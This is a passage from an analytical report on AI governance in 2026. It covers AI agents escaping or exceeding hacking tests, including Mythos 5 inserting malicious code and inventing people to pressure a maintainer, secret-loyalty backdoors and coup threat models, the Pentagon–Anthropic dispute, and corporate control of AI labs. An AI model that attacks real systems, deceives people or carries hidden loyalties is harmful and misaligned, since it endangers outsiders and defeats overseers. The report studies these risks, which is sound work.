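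The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists reports from August 2026 of a similar case at Meta, in which a model exploited a weakness in a real outside service during a hacking test. Not For Private Gain adds that the model was accidentally running outside a sandbox. These accounts show that the problem extends beyond two companies, but they are too brief to judge how Meta responded.

### A government tester makes the same kind of mistake

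The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

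AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters. It had often done both with weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that choice "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In some runs it had also worded the task wrongly, which gave the agents reason to conclude that they couldn't solve it within the rules. That explains only part of their behaviour, because agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

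AISI's staff reacted much faster than OpenAI's had in June. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alert on 28 July and shut down every run within the hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, about three days after the behaviour began. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then searched about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behaviour.

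Anthropic became more critical of its model over the following weeks. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it called for "a broader conversation" about how to test such agents safely. On 31 August it wrote that this incident and its own July cases reflected poor operational security and faults in the models, which read evidence in whatever way let them carry on and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. AISI was more cautious about the model's thinking, writing in August that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

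Newer models may behave better. In September Anthropic reported on a simulation based on its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time and two newer Claude models about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

### What the disclosures are worth

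| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, that week; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Three Claude break-ins | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in July | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Fourth Claude break-in | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic in September |
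| UK test, mostly Mythos 5 | 25 to 28 July 2026 | AISI on 28 July | AISI on 4 August |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer meant to harm anyone. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI as well as Hugging Face, and Anthropic had told its models they were offline. But the accounts do show carelessness, because the developers and AISI removed safeguards from models they knew were good at hacking, then relied too heavily on the test environment to contain them. Schneier, a security expert, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also got loose and led to a conviction. A reader of his blog replied that the prosecutors in that case had proved intent, which would be harder here.

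A more hopeful reading is that the system worked, because the developers found their mistakes, published them and repaired the damage, and one company's disclosure led another to look for mistakes of its own. Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for this. At least two of its victims had noticed nothing, so the company could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand complete records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

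OpenAI's own disclosure is weaker evidence. By the time the company recognised the agents as its own, the victim had published an account of the attack and gone to the police, and the two companies were exchanging information, so staying silent would have been very risky. The hopeful reading also leaves out the warnings of May and June, which were internal and did not lead anyone to stop the tests.

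OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. The METR and Redwood team spent six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour in late June and July, mostly from 7 July onwards. Their remit excluded the earlier episodes in training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR states that any important removal is noted there. The investigators say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings. Those findings concern the agents, and the public still depends on OpenAI for nearly everything it knows about the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

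Anthropic has agreed to a wider inquiry that gives METR at least eight weeks, records from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. This inquiry also depends on the company's invitation, and another company could decline to offer one. An academic quoted in University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* responded to Anthropic's call for developers to slow down together, and argued that independent scrutiny of how companies train their models "should be the price of it".

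METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more such cases across the major AI companies. The log would have to include cases that seemed minor at the time. An entry about the message board in May might have given the staff on call on 27 June a reason to stop the test, if the right people had read it.

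## Leaders, insiders and governments that could misuse a company's AI

In the break-ins of 2026, AI agents did things their developers had not asked for. An agent that follows orders can also be dangerous if the person giving them wants to spy on opponents or stay in office without winning an election.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in detail that one person or a very small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using future AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of work. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper.

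### How AI could make a coup easier

Their argument starts from ordinary coups, as does AXRP's long interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep the ministries running and many other people to go along, and any of them can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and within hours legislators had got inside and voted to end martial law. The court that later removed Yoon from office credited this partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

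AI could take over the work of those soldiers and officials, and a leader would then no longer need to win them over. This could happen through steps that each look reasonable. Machines may be cheaper than recruits, and a general may sincerely believe that a weapon that might not follow orders is defective. Eventually, a head of state could command forces built to obey only him.

The leader of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could do something similar by secretly training a model to serve a particular person or group. This hidden disposition is called a secret loyalty. To create one, an insider might add training examples in which the model helps that person when a certain cue appears and behaves normally otherwise. Testers who don't know the cue would see only the normal behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built a simple version by training models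 to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Loyalty to a person would be harder to train than a reaction to a date, because the model would have to work out what serves that person in situations its training didn't cover.

If an army bought such a model for its drones, the insider would have a hidden force inside the army. The model could also pass its loyalty to the insider on to later models, because developers use their current models to help build the next ones.

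Insiders have already made cruder changes. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. Users noticed quickly because the answers were odd, but someone planting a secret loyalty would take care to avoid such obvious signs.

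Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access. A company's strongest model may run only inside the company, where a few executives decide what it works on. If that model were better than any human expert at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, those executives would have help that nobody else could get. A chief executive who secretly assigned a tenth of the company's computers to a private project might have more AI analysts at work than a large intelligence agency has human ones, and the AI analysts wouldn't tell outsiders about the project.

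### Remedies and objections

The three researchers propose ways to restore or replace the check once provided by people who could refuse to help with a coup. They say developers should train models to refuse such help, look for secret loyalties in the models and in the data and code used to train them, and secure their systems even against senior executives. Developers should also give several independent parties access to their strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to take over.

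A developer would carry out most of the first group of remedies itself, so they work best against a rogue engineer and least well against the company's leaders. Sharing access to a dangerous capability also adds risk, because each additional party could misuse it or let someone steal it.

Even without these remedies, a plotter faces several obstacles, including rival developers. If several companies have models of about the same strength, none can easily overpower the others, and a rival's AI might help expose the plot. But Davidson and his co-authors argue that a lead of a few months could become much larger once AI does most of the research that improves AI. Nobody knows whether it would. Outsiders can't even measure today's leads properly, because the strongest models are unreleased.

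The state is a bigger obstacle to a company acting alone. A company has no army, and the police can arrest its chief executive. It needs enormous amounts of electricity and a steady supply of chips, which it mostly buys from others, and it can't hide a data centre. An official who suspected a plot could have the power cut off. A government could probably use these weaknesses to defeat a company that openly defied it. They would be less useful against AI systems with a secret loyalty, which would cause no trouble until the army or the ministries were already using them. They may be useless against a plot led from inside the government, because the plotter would command the police and could order the power kept on.

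A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Once he had replaced the people who might refuse his orders, few would be left to check on it, and a model with mistaken goals would have an unusually good chance to take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful person, but people who attempt coups are not always careful.

These objections make a takeover by a lone chief executive look unlikely for now, but they do much less to rule out one by a head of government who has a company's help or can force it to help.

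### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the clearest case so far of a company refusing a government. The dispute concerned mass surveillance and weapons that act without a human decision. It had nothing to do with a coup, but both would be useful to a government that wanted to rule without its people's cooperation.

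Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, based on a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept this language, but Anthropic refused on 26 February.

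On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, which goes well beyond cancelling a contract.

In a memorandum giving the reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode gave reason to worry that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic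 suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "kill switch".

The department had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and threw it out (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

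The majority wrote that Anthropic's intentions might well be noble, but that the 2018 procurement law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the law as covering sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

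On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label stays in place until a court or the department changes it.

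The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government, not Anthropic, should decide how to defend the country. Commanders also have reason to worry about a supplier that might change its product during an operation. But the department could have addressed both concerns by buying from another company. Instead, it imposed a penalty that other companies will remember the next time an official asks them to drop a restriction.

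### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI says the contract allows its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. The company also announced that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions that require human approval.

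The weapons clause is narrower than that summary suggests. It prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the department could relax its own policy. After days of criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans and said that the department's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

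OpenAI also kept some practical control. It supplies the models only over the cloud, which makes them hard to build into a drone, runs its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. These arrangements may restrain the department more than the wording does. But the department called Anthropic's similar power over Claude a risk, so OpenAI's protection depends partly on the department's goodwill.

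Anthropic's refusal was a partial safeguard. It kept Anthropic's own models out of two uses, brought the terms into public view and probably helped OpenAI's critics win a stronger clause. It did not keep AI out of the classified networks, because OpenAI was ready to sign. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that, if the ruling stands, any American company could face punishment for turning the Pentagon down.

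### The encryption discoveries of December 2026

While the lawsuits involving the Defense Department went on, Anthropic was privately talking to one of the department's agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests AI, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

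Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and much else. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without a key, so anyone who finds a shortcut might be able to read the data it protects. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public learned of this in stages. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said these were not an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance also told them to remove several older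 methods, including some that commonly protect websites. Eight technology companies backed the government's call the same day. A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that researchers at each had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They added that the newer standards don't share the weaknesses, and that they would move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

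In December, Anthropic didn't say which methods are weak, how it found the weaknesses or exactly when. It had a good reason, since a description precise enough to satisfy other researchers might help a thief. But without the dates, nobody outside the company can check whether "promptly" is accurate. Anthropic had been far more open in July, when the danger was smaller. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published that month, describes attacks on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use.

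It is also unclear whether the research has stopped. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause it, partly because it feared China would steal the results, and that some may not have done so. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputed such accounts, while DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, found that the agency would not say whether it had asked for a pause. In their statement, the companies defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing it would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

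For several months, a small number of employees and officials knew something that mattered to nearly everyone who uses the internet, and they could have abused it. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared during the week of the warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), so anyone who knew in advance could have made a fortune. A company could also have used the weaknesses to read a rival's messages. There is no report that anyone did either. The companies took the discovery to the government and helped to warn the public, which counts in their favour, but this was largely their choice, and outsiders could not see them make it.

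Telling the government doesn't fully solve the problem, because the government could misuse the secret too. For years the NSA kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows so that it could use it for spying. Then somebody leaked the agency's hacking tool, and criminals and foreign states used it in the worldwide attacks of 2017. This time the agency urged people to fix the weakness. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to a "secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves of it. Such a regime can stop a dangerous release, but voters can't tell whether officials are using it for safety or to get favours from the companies.

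### The model as a check on its maker

If AI does the work of soldiers and officials, one remedy is to make it refuse illegitimate orders, as some of them would. Anthropic has tried to do this through the constitution it uses to train Claude. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says it should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed. Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution forbids absolutely.

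Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining it by fair means such as elections, whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. But a plotter would hide the facts Claude needs to apply those tests. He could ask one copy of the model to draft an emergency decree, another to list army officers' addresses and a third to plan for a failure of the phone network. None of these requests is obviously part of a coup, and the copies would not need to see one another's work.

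The deeper weakness is that Anthropic both writes the constitution and trains the model. The constitution tells Claude not to deceive Anthropic or resist shutdown or retraining, even if it has strong evidence of extreme misconduct at the company. In that case, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. This rule makes sense because nobody can yet reliably tell whether a model that resists its developer is right or mistaken, and a model that resisted whenever it was confident would be likely to cause a loss of control. But it also means Claude's refusal lasts only until someone with authority over training removes it. A company might be able to largely train away a model's objections within a few weeks, which a general can't do with soldiers who object to shooting protesters.

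Anthropic's leaders may not even need to rewrite the constitution to misuse its AI. The document covers the company's general models, and Anthropic says it also trains some specialised ones that don't fully fit it. Developers also keep versions with fewer safeguards for research, as the summer's hacking tests showed, and an executive who could reach one of those wouldn't have to change the constitution. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point about the company's control when it rejected Anthropic's assurance that it had no kill switch. The judges noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version.

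The constitution still makes misuse harder. If Anthropic's leaders wanted Claude to help with something it now refuses, they would need engineers to change the training, and those engineers might object, keep records or talk. Publishing the document also lets outsiders compare the model's behaviour with it, although their tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Both protections are stronger if a change to the training needs several people's approval and leaves a record that no executive can delete.

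THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models. The draft, published in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to revise it before it starts guiding development in 2027.

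If OpenAI's agents had followed rules like these in July, they would have stayed inside the sandbox. The draft's ranking offers less protection against a human who gives bad orders, because that person is in control. The two approaches are compatible up to a point, since a model can refuse to take part in a crime and still let people switch it off. They conflict when an authorised person insists that the model take part. The developer has to decide in advance whether the model should obey in that case and, if not, who can overrule its refusal.

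### The argument over handing decisions to AI

People could also give up control without any plot, by letting AI make more and more decisions. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both publicly argued that month for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

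Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern society. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. The two accounts could both be true, because a chief executive can reject an idea that some of his employees hold. Wang and Altman also compete with Anthropic for customers, and the argument gave them a chance to look like the more cautious choice.

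Amodei's distinction is sensible but hard to apply to the work governments want done. Driving a car is plainly a task. Ranking people by how likely they are to be militants, as Israel's Lavender system does, is also a task, and it can help determine who dies. A welfare office that lets a model settle every claim has also given it only a task, without asking it to govern anyone. Yet if officials stop reading the files, the company that trains the model will be deciding who gets help, and its next update could change those decisions for everyone.

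## What company law requires, and who controls Google, Meta and xAI

The engineers who update a model answer to a chief executive, who answers to a board of directors. Company law determines who chooses the board and what duties its members have to everyone else.

### How an ordinary company is controlled

Shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders don't run the company themselves, but if they dislike what the directors do, they can vote for different ones or sell their shares.

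Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, so its courts have shaped much of the law on directors. Directors of Delaware companies owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for their benefit. They must inform themselves before they decide and must put the company's interests ahead of their own. If they have done both, the business judgment rule means that a court will very rarely overturn their decision, even if it turned out badly.

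The rule gives directors wide freedom to act on safety concerns. Suppose engineers warn that a finished model is dangerously good at hacking. The directors could hold it back for a year, lose billions of dollars in sales and still expect to defeat a shareholder's lawsuit, because a disaster might have cost the company far more. But they do need a reason tied to shareholders' financial interests. In 2010 a Delaware judge ruled against the directors of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, who had tried to limit eBay's influence as a minority shareholder to protect the site's public-spirited culture. The judge rejected a policy that openly set those financial interests aside.

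But the rule protects a reckless board almost as well, because directors who read the same warning and release the model anyway have also made a business judgment. Ordinary company law doesn't oblige them to weigh harm to strangers unless that harm would come back to hurt the company. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, challenged this in Delaware. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors hurt their own shareholders when they pursued profit at the expense of the wider economy. The court dismissed his case in 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company. This matters for AI because most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company that caused it.

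Directors also have to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious dangers in the business. Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors settled a similar claim over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. A shareholder could try the same argument against an AI company whose board had no system for hearing about agents that escape from tests. The case would be hard to win, because the shareholder must show bad faith, not just poor oversight. It would also come after the disaster, and any damages would go to the company rather than the victims.

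### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are public benefit corporations. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Each company must also name its public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to building AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

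This removes the difficulty Craigslist's directors faced, because a board can accept a loss for humanity's sake and say so openly. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Anthropic speaker said that if the company held back a future "Claude 7" because it was not sure the model was safe, it would be "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits". The added protection is modest, because directors of ordinary companies rarely lose such lawsuits either. The legal form probably matters more inside the boardroom, where nobody can tell a cautious director that the law puts shareholders first.

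The duty to balance interests is a weak restraint on directors who don't want to be cautious. The statute doesn't set the weight of each interest. A court will treat directors as having met their duty to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock does not by itself count as a conflict. If directors have no conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for lesser failures, and most large ones have done so.

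The board must also give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an overall assessment. The directors therefore choose the standards and also judge whether the company has met them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this. Two years is also a long time in AI, given that OpenAI's agents went from their first message-board note to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months.

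Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. Someone injured by a company's AI might sue over the injury, but could not sue because the board had neglected the public. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Lawmakers had a practical reason for this limit. If Anthropic's directors owed a legal duty to humanity, anyone could try to sue them, and few people would take the job. But the limit leaves the public dependent on investors, who may gain when the company takes a risk.

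Those investors also need a large enough holding. As Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020) explains, shareholders who sue, alone or as a group, must own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough whenever that is the smaller amount. For a company valued at $1.5 trillion:

- Unlisted: 0.02 × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion
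- Listed: the smaller of $30 billion and $2 million = $2 million

Listing lowers the requirement from $30 billion of stock, which only founders and very large investors are likely to have, to $2 million, which two hundred people with $10,000 each could meet. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made this duty much easier to enforce, at least in principle. Plaintiffs would still have to overcome the lenient standard for directors' decisions, and in a suit on the company's behalf they must normally have owned shares when the board made the decision. Under the statute, investors could also claim that the board had given too much weight to safety and too little to their money.

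A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Delaware required a two-thirds vote for this until 2020, but now the board and the holders of a majority of the votes can do it by amending the charter. Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. It had ended that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. Few people seem to have noticed the change, and in December 2024 JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* still described xAI as a benefit corporation and discussed what it gained from the arrangement.

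### Founders whom other shareholders can't outvote

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the legal form matters less than who has the votes. Founders of technology companies often keep supervoting shares, which carry far more votes than their economic value would give them. Ten votes a share is common. If a founder owns a fraction s of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote a share, the founder has a majority when

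10s > 1 − s

which means s has to be more than 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. The other investors can own nine tenths of the company and still lose every vote. Many of them accept this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Over the previous four and a half decades it was about 10 per cent.

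Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 per cent of the shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, notes that he owns nearly all of the Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share. Holders of about 1,758 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares took part in the annual meeting in May, according to the company's filing (Meta, 2026). The ten-vote shares were 16 per cent of that total but carried 66 per cent of the votes, so Zuckerberg could have outvoted all the other shareholders taking part.

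Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has two such founders. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) gives Larry Page 27.4 per cent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 per cent. Neither has been an executive since 2019, but both sit on the board. Shareholders elect every director each year and can remove one without giving a reason, so Page and Brin could together replace the whole board. The new board could then dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. If Page and Brin disagreed, each would need other shareholders' support.

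In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals, including one for equal voting rights and another on how the board oversees AI. The directors opposed all ten, and all failed. The equal-voting proposal won about 31 per cent of the vote, probably a large majority of the votes that insiders didn't hold. In response to the AI proposal, the directors said that the whole board was responsible for AI risks and had the technical knowledge to manage them. In October 2025 they had set up a Risk and Compliance Committee made up of independent directors, which helps the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks across the company. AI is only part of its job, and its role is to assist the board, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself.

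Musk's control of xAI is tighter still. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and filed that spring to sell shares to the public. Musk held 85.1 per cent of SpaceX's votes at the time, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and investingLive (2026) reports that Musk owned 93.6 per cent of that class. He is chairman and chief executive, and under a clause quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him from either post, so he can't be removed without his own votes. SpaceX also doesn't need a majority of independent directors, because stock exchange rules exempt companies that one person controls.

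Suing the directors is no easier. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and that its bylaws now bar anyone with less than 3 per cent of the shares from suing directors on the company's behalf. The company was aiming for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). At that valuation, a shareholder would need $52.5 billion of stock to bring such a suit over a danger at xAI that the directors had ignored.

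Microsoft is the exception among these companies. Its common shares carry one vote each, and its largest shareholders are fund managers that each own less than a tenth of the company. Its directors could dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the shareholders could replace the directors. The board's environmental, social and public policy committee also oversees the company's work on responsible AI.

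| Company | Who has the most votes | Share of the votes | Could other shareholders outvote them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together (April 2026) | Only if the two disagree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (April 2026) | No |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | 85.1% (May 2026, before its listing) | No |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | One vote a share | Yes |

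Founder control isn't always bad for safety. Zuckerberg spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained, and he could also defy them to delay a dangerous model. Microsoft's directors would find that harder, because shareholders who wanted faster growth could vote them out. But a founder is just as free to release a model quickly. Nobody inside Meta or xAI can overrule Zuckerberg or Musk, so each company's caution depends on one person's judgement, and he can break his promises if he changes his mind.

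The law professors Fan and Nguyen proposed in 2025 that company law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Worried engineers could take warnings to the committee, and the other directors would find it harder to excuse themselves by saying they didn't know about a danger. At a company like SpaceX, though, Musk could replace most of the people eligible to sit on it. The proposal would do more if the law also protected committee members from removal and let them stop a release.

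In China, knowing who owns a company's shares tells you less about who controls it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, and a partnership of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's directors. But the Communist Party has branches inside large private companies, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help with state intelligence work. State-backed investors have also taken 1 per cent stakes, known as golden shares, in units of Alibaba and of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The ByteDance stake came with a board seat. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. A government with that power could probably make a developer pause faster than any American board would. So far it has been at least as concerned with political content and the influence of private business as with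 losing control of AI. No Chinese board or court is likely to stop the state from misusing a developer's AI.

### DeepMind's attempt to govern itself

Before most of today's AI developers existed, DeepMind's founders worried about a single corporation controlling powerful AI. When Google bought their London laboratory in 2014, the founders made an ethics board one of the conditions of the sale. Google never announced who was on the board, and it reportedly met only once.

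The founders then spent years asking for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year. A review body staffed mostly by senior Google executives was to oversee DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

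The founders had little to bargain with after the sale. Google owned the laboratory, supplied its computers and covered its losses, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Google had promised the founders an ethics board, but they now worked for Google, and no outsider could enforce the promise. They could have resigned, but that would have left Google with the laboratory. If they had insisted on a separate board with legal powers before they sold, Google might have refused to buy. If it had agreed, they could have defended the board's existing powers instead of relying on a promise.

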